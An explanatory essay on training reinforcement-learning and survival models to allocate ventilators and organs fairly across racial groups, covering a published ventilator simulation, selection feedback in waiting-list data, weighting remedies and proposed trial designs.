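Some researchers train software to allocate care instead of only predicting survival. Li and colleagues did this for ventilators with reinforcement learning, in which software makes many decisions in a simulation and learns which ones lead to the most reward.

They used the records of 11,773 intensive-care admissions to Northwestern Medicine's hospitals between March 2020 and January 2023. All of these patients had received a ventilator. The software trained on the first 16 months and faced its final test on the last 15. Each simulated day works as follows:

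1. New patients arrive who need a ventilator.
2. A neural network looks at all the patients together, using 38 facts about each, such as vital signs and other illnesses. For each patient, it estimates the future reward with a ventilator and without one.
3. Patients who already have a ventilator keep it. The free ones go to the new patients for whom the two estimates differ most.
4. Patients with a ventilator follow the course in their real records. The simulation assumes that those without one die.
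5. The software receives its reward, which it uses to improve its later decisions.

The daily reward is

survivors − deaths − 0.1 · (ventilators in use) − 1,000 · Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

Here pₖ is racial group k's share of the patients who have needed a ventilator so far, and qₖ is its share of those who received one. (The published formula adds the last term, presumably by mistake, since the text describes it as a penalty.) The penalty is zero when the shares match. If 20% of the patients in need were Black and 80% white, but 15% of the ventilators had gone to Black patients and 85% to white patients, the sum would be 0.009 and the penalty 9 points. A death in place of a survival lowers the score by two points, so a day with this imbalance lowers it as much as four or five such deaths.

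The software keeps a running count of ventilator recipients by race, so a patient's priority can depend on the race of earlier recipients. Anyone who objects to using race in a score will object to this too.

Li and colleagues compared the system with a lottery and several triage plans. The table shows their results for 40 ventilators and a peak demand of 85. Survivors are shown as a percentage of the number who would live without a shortage.

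| Rule | Survivors | Black patients who got a ventilator | White patients who did | Lowest group's rate as a share of the highest's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| SOFA | 80.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% | 92.4% |
| SOFA, other illnesses and age | 82.0% | 74.3% | 78.8% | 90.7% |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 84.8% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
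| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

Without the penalty, the software saved more people than any existing plan but had the widest gap between Black and white patients. Adding the penalty removed most of that gap without reducing the number of people saved. Equal rates are easier to defend here than in many other settings because doctors had already decided that every patient needed a ventilator.

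It is unclear why the software favoured white patients. Black patients in the records were slightly less likely to die, but they spent longer on a ventilator, an average of 5.9 days compared with 4.3. This may have counted against them, because software designed to maximise survivors can save more people by choosing patients who will soon free the machine for someone else. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Hispanic patients needed ventilators the longest and still received them at a fairly high rate.

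### What the ventilator simulation cannot show

The results depend on how many patients die without a ventilator, which can't be learned from the records because every patient in them had one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Health Care Resources* (2023), a longer version of the paper, tests alternatives to the assumption that all patients without a ventilator die. If they all die, the learned system saves 90.5% of the possible survivors, compared with 88.4% for the plan that combines SOFA, other illnesses and age. If only one in ten dies, the figures are 96.4% and 96.1%, so the system's advantage almost disappears.

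Survival is higher in those runs because they seem to let hospitals reassign ventilators every day. Daily reassignment raises survival under the SOFA plan from 80.9% to 87.9%, a larger gain than switching from SOFA to the learned system without reassignment, which raises it to 85.4%. But reassignment means taking ventilators from patients who still need them, and American states disagree about whether to allow that.

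The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the software's decisions and that nothing else changes. In a real shortage, overstretched staff might keep fewer patients alive than the hospitals in the records, which had enough ventilators. Doctors who knew the rule might change when they ask for a ventilator, much as heart doctors may choose balloon pumps to raise a patient's status.

### How each rule shapes the next model

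Organ allocation has a similar gap in its data, because nobody can observe how long transplant recipients would have lived without a transplant. The rule used to select recipients therefore affects the data available to train the next model.

Suppose groups 1 and 2 each have 100 patients who look equally ill on the day they join the list. In each group, 50 soon deteriorate and have a 60% chance of dying within a year without a transplant. The other 50 stay stable and have a 20% chance, so the true risk is 40% in both groups. The sickest patients get offers first, but group 2's hospitals decline more offers. As a result, 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate get a transplant in group 1, but only 10 of the 50 do in group 2. For simplicity, all the transplants happen before any deaths.

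| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated patients left waiting | 10, of whom 6 die | 40, of whom 24 die |
| Stable patients left waiting | 50, of whom 10 die | 50, of whom 10 die |
| Death rate among those left waiting | 16 of 60, or 27% | 34 of 90, or 38% |
| True risk without a transplant | 40% | 40% |

A new model that predicts risk from patients' condition when they join the list will predict lower risk for group 1 and move its members down the list. Treating the transplants as ordinary censoring produces the same error. Fairness checks will also be misleading, because a perfectly accurate score tested against these records will seem to overstate risk in both groups, and by far more in group 1.

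The error may partly correct itself. If group 1 loses priority, more of its sickest patients will die waiting, and those deaths will be in the data used to train a later model. But the correction comes only after those patients have died and someone has refitted the model.

The usual remedy is to weight the patients who remain on the list. In group 1, a patient who deteriorated had a 20% chance of remaining, so each one who remained counts as five. The six deaths among them then count as 30, and adding the ten deaths among stable patients gives 40 out of 100. In group 2, the chance was 80%, so each one counts as 1.25. The 24 deaths also count as 30, and the estimate is 40% for both groups.

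Weighting would fail if all 50 of the patients who deteriorated had received transplants, because nobody would be left to represent them. If one had been left, that patient would count as 50, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether they lived or died. Weighting also requires a record of whatever influenced the doctors' choice of patients. If doctors picked the 40 who looked frailest and didn't record frailty, the other ten would be healthier than the people they represent. Britain's developers used this kind of weighting, and their model still treated being in hospital as a sign of lower risk.

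A lottery among patients with similar scores would show how similar patients fare with and without the treatment, because everyone in it would have a known chance of not getting the treatment. It would also sacrifice little expected benefit.

Lottery data do not fully solve the problem, however. When Li and colleagues trained their software only on allocations made by lottery, it saved as many lives, but the lowest group's rate fell from 95.2% to 91.7% of the highest's. They suggest that a lottery produces few unequal allocations, so the software had little chance to learn that these carry a penalty. That may be right, but training on the SOFA plan's less equal allocations gave nearly the same result, 92.2%. Both falls are larger than the typical variation between runs, about two percentage points.

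### Testing a fair model on a real waiting list

There appears to be no published case of a health system allocating care with a survival model trained to be fair across groups, and no trial of such a model on people waiting for care. Keya and colleagues, Hu and Chen, Zhang and Weiss, and Do and colleagues all tested their methods on past records, some of them unrelated to healthcare.

The closest real-world evidence comes from changes experts made by hand to fix known faults. After the United States added sex to its liver score, women's share of transplants rose relative to their share of the waiting list. Restoring lost waiting time moved many Black patients up the kidney list. These cases suggest that changing a rule can change access, but they don't show whether a general fairness penalty would, especially since some penalties can improve a model's fairness figures without changing the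 order of the queue.

A health system could check at little cost whether a fairer model would change who gets care. Each time an organ or place became available, it could calculate both the current ranking and the fairer one, but still allocate by the current one. After a year, it would know how often the two rankings put different people first and which groups those people belonged to. If the rankings rarely differed, a trial of the fairer model would be pointless.

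If the two models often differed, the best test would be to split new applicants at random between two waiting lists, each with half of the places. One list would use the ordinary model and the other the fairer one. Applicants would compete only within their own list, so researchers could compare how many members of each group received care, and how many died or entered a nursing home, including those who never got a place. Researchers would also need to record declined offers and exceptions, to find out whether changes in the ranking affected who received care.

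This would suit a home-care programme like Maryland's. It would be harder to do with organs, because splitting the list would leave fewer possible recipients for each donor and could harm patients who are difficult to match. Small groups would also be difficult to study. If half of a group's members normally receive care, detecting a rise to 55% would require about 1,560 members on each list, under the usual statistical standards. Britain's liver list had 96 patients aged 17 to 29 in the scheme's first year, so at that rate a trial in this age group would take more than 30 years.

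Such a trial would also miss any effect on who joins the list. Doctors might refer more patients from a group once its chances improved, or stop referring patients who now seemed unlikely to get a place. To measure these changes, researchers would have to assign one of the two models to each region and follow everyone with the disease from diagnosis, including those never referred.
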